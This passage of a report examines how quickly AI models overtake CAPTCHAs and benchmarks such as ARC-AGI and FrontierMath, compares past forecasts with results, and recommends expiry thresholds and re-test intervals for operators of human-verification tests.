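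The winner of the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles, and by June 2024 the record was 39%. Extending that trend in a straight line would have put the average person's score of 64% in reach in about 2029, but OpenAI's o3 passed it in December 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that companies had spent years making language models larger, which hardly helped on these puzzles, whereas the models that solved them worked through a problem step by step before answering. Models without that ability still did poorly in March 2026. A forecast based on one kind of program may therefore not hold for the next kind.

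Early scores on the third version of the puzzles misled forecasters even more quickly. The best score rose from 0.26% to 0.43% in about five weeks. If it had kept gaining the same number of points each week, it would have taken more than 50 years to reach 100%. If it had kept growing by the same proportion, it would have taken about a year, but it reached 100% in four months.

ARC Prize's own forecast about these games was also wrong. It had expected action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, to keep distinguishing people from AI. Within six months of the launch, GPT-6 Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that the model used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

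ARC Prize found a more abrupt change. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, which would also explain why scores stayed near zero and then jumped. Pass rates on a CAPTCHA could jump in the same way, because a program almost never passes until it understands the puzzle, and then may pass most of the time.

A longer record doesn't solve the problem. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to measure the length of task, in human working time, that models could complete half the time without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the model was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all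 the tasks, but even the low end of its wider range, eight minutes, exceeds the 2028 forecast.

### Watching for early signs

The clearest early sign that a test is nearing expiry is a general model passing it, or a close copy of it, without training for the task. Attackers then no longer need labelled examples or a specialist. An operator can also track how well models perform the separate skills a puzzle needs, such as reading the picture, pointing accurately and finishing in time.

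ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate an item in a screenshot from an instruction describing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores without tools of 92.7% for that model, 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The rise from 76.9% to 92.7% makes a larger difference on the many puzzles that need several correct clicks. If each click were as hard as a ScreenSpot-Pro item, and errors were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would get five clicks right 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 68%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real puzzles differ in how small their targets are and an agent can sometimes correct a bad click. But they suggest that operators shouldn't count on misplaced clicks to stop agents, as they did in 2025.

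Models are also getting faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra also scores higher. The slowest models on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs took at least 16 minutes on a complex puzzle. Three more speedups by the same ratio as from Sol to Astra would cut 16 minutes to about two and a half, close to the time limit a sign-up page might set.

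A low score that doesn't fit a model's other results is also a warning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games, since the model had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. With the two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

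A test can also fail without early signs. A specialist program was solving most of Google's picture grids in 2016, years before general models could. Google's hand-gesture check accepted a still photograph, a flaw that no measure of AI skill would have predicted. Early signs can be false alarms too. Browser agents that could use ordinary web pages still failed hCaptcha's hard puzzles in 2026.

How far a sign should move a forecast depends on how often it appears before a break and how often it appears without one. Suppose an operator starts with the 29% chance of a break within six months that a one-year median implies, and that better pointing scores come before 80% of breaks but also appear in 30% of periods without one. If the sign appears, the chance of a break rises to about 52%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 11%. The 80% and 30% are invented because nobody appears to have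 measured these rates for CAPTCHAs. An operator that keeps records of its own tests could replace them with measured rates.

### How past forecasts turned out

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to forecast AI scores on four tests. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams, Something Something v2 tests understanding of video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a program can still recognise pictures that someone has altered to fool it. A year later, *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the results.

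Other groups have since kept similar records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions made in 2022 by experts and by superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks *AI 2027*, a scenario written by its own staff. The forecasts in the table are medians or crowd estimates, except for the single scenario.

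| Forecast made | What it covered | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | reached July 2025 |
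| around January 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| around January 2025 | RE-Bench (AI engineering, expert = 1), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| around January 2025 | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| around January 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| around January 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
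| April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |

The forecast for MATH was far too low. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. They gave AI only about a one in four chance of scoring more than 50.3% by 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022.

The MATH result also came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so one day earlier the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic about AI. A forecast's apparent error can depend heavily on the day someone checks it.

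Some forecasters did learn from this. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the next year's results fell well within his expected ranges (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated MMLU for a second year.

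By 2025, some forecasts had overestimated AI progress and others had underestimated it. The clearest overestimates were for SWE-bench Verified, where forecasts from the survey, the *AI 2027* scenario and some of the scenario's staff, forecasting separately, were all too high. AI Futures Project estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Many of these forecasters expected rapid AI progress in general, and half of those in the survey expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

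The starting scores may explain some of the pattern. SWE-bench Verified was already at 55% to 72% when people made their forecasts, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so scores had little room to rise. Cybench started at 35% and OSWorld at 24.5%, and both ended far higher than the median forecast. A CAPTCHA worth using has a machine pass rate near zero, so it resembles MATH in 2021 more than SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The FrontierMath record had also been near zero, at 2%, but OpenAI's o3 had raised it to 24% by the time most people made their forecasts, so the survey's accuracy on FrontierMath is little help in forecasting a test that still starts near zero.

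Forecasts of AI progress made in 2026 have again looked too slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked for the longest software task, in expert working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that a METR researcher published forecasts on 14 January and within weeks felt that those for software were "much too conservative".

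The 2022 tournament gives weak support for forecasting a CAPTCHA's pass rate by extending its trend in a straight line. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. But the 38 resolved questions also covered energy and weapons, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where such rules do well. In a separate Metaculus tournament, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research output.

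### Will a weakness still be there next year?

Given a median life of one year, a weakness that a test relies on today has an even chance of closing within a year. Some weaknesses have closed faster, as when the record on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in under a year. But people mostly forecast benchmarks that AI companies are trying hard to beat. Weaknesses that nobody has a commercial reason to fix may last longer, as the one behind the ASCII art test has so far.

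A claim that AI can't do something needs a date. "AI can't score 85% on FrontierMath" was true at the end of 2025, when a Metaculus question with 293 forecasters, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, resolved as "No". It was out of date by the following September, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section. Only 23% of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

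The claim must also state the test conditions. The 69.6% score on MATH in 2023 was for models without a calculator. Soon afterwards, as a reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out, GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could run code. The contest's no-calculator rule made sense for measuring mathematical skill, but an attacker wouldn't follow it, so an operator should ask what AI can do with any tools and settings available to a customer.

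*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency on games that an AI sees for the first time, averaged over all the private games, so people can check whether an AI has done it. It also describes machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as "still well outside our reach", but it gives no date or test for this claim, so no score could show whether it still holds.

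A test can be publicly broken well after AI models become able to pass it. One participant in the 2022 forecasts did not answer the MMLU question because they "knew the GPT-4 result many months before the public". GPT-5.6 Sol could already do far better on the ARC games than its official score showed, and the free models that passed reCAPTCHA in September 2026 were years old by then. An operator who waits for a published break will usually find out late, cannot know in advance how late, and can shorten the delay only by re-testing.

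### Setting review dates

Before relying on a test, an operator should write down the expiry point, the threshold and the date of the next re-test, so that no one can move the threshold once the results are in. ARC Prize had to change its own threshold after launch. It first compared models with the second-best human player on each level, but found that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a player's score.

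The point at which a test expires should depend on how much damage a program that passes it can do. A free email service worried mainly about spam could retire a test once programs pass it more cheaply than hired workers. A bank that verifies new customers by their faces might have to stop relying on a test after a single convincing fake.

The threshold determines how many attempts a re-test needs. Under the 1% standard, a model has to fail about 300 puzzles in a row before the operator can be 95% confident that its true pass rate is below 1%. At early-2026 prices for Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, 300 attempts would cost under $4 with Gemini 3 Flash and about $7,000 with GPT-5.2. An operator could run the cheap model at every re-test and the expensive one less often. The re-test should use fresh puzzles, the same time limit as the live page and each model's strongest settings, and it should also cover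 the fallback.

The hazard rate then determines how often to re-test. If an operator accepts a 10% chance that the test breaks between re-tests, the interval can be about 55 days for a median lifetime of one year, or about 93 days at the pooled estimate of 0.41 a year. If the rate for the one-year median doubles annually, the interval should shrink to about 27 days after the first year. The operator should also re-test whenever a new leading model comes out, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped as companies released new models.

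For example, an email provider that re-tested its sign-up puzzle on 5 December 2026 could record that the puzzle expires when any general model on sale solves at least 1% of 300 fresh puzzles, with two minutes allowed for each. With a 55-day interval, the next re-test is due by 29 January 2027. If a replacement takes six months to build, the provider should start building it now, because a puzzle with a median remaining life of one year has a 29% chance of being broken before the replacement is ready, or 34% if the hazard rate is doubling every year.
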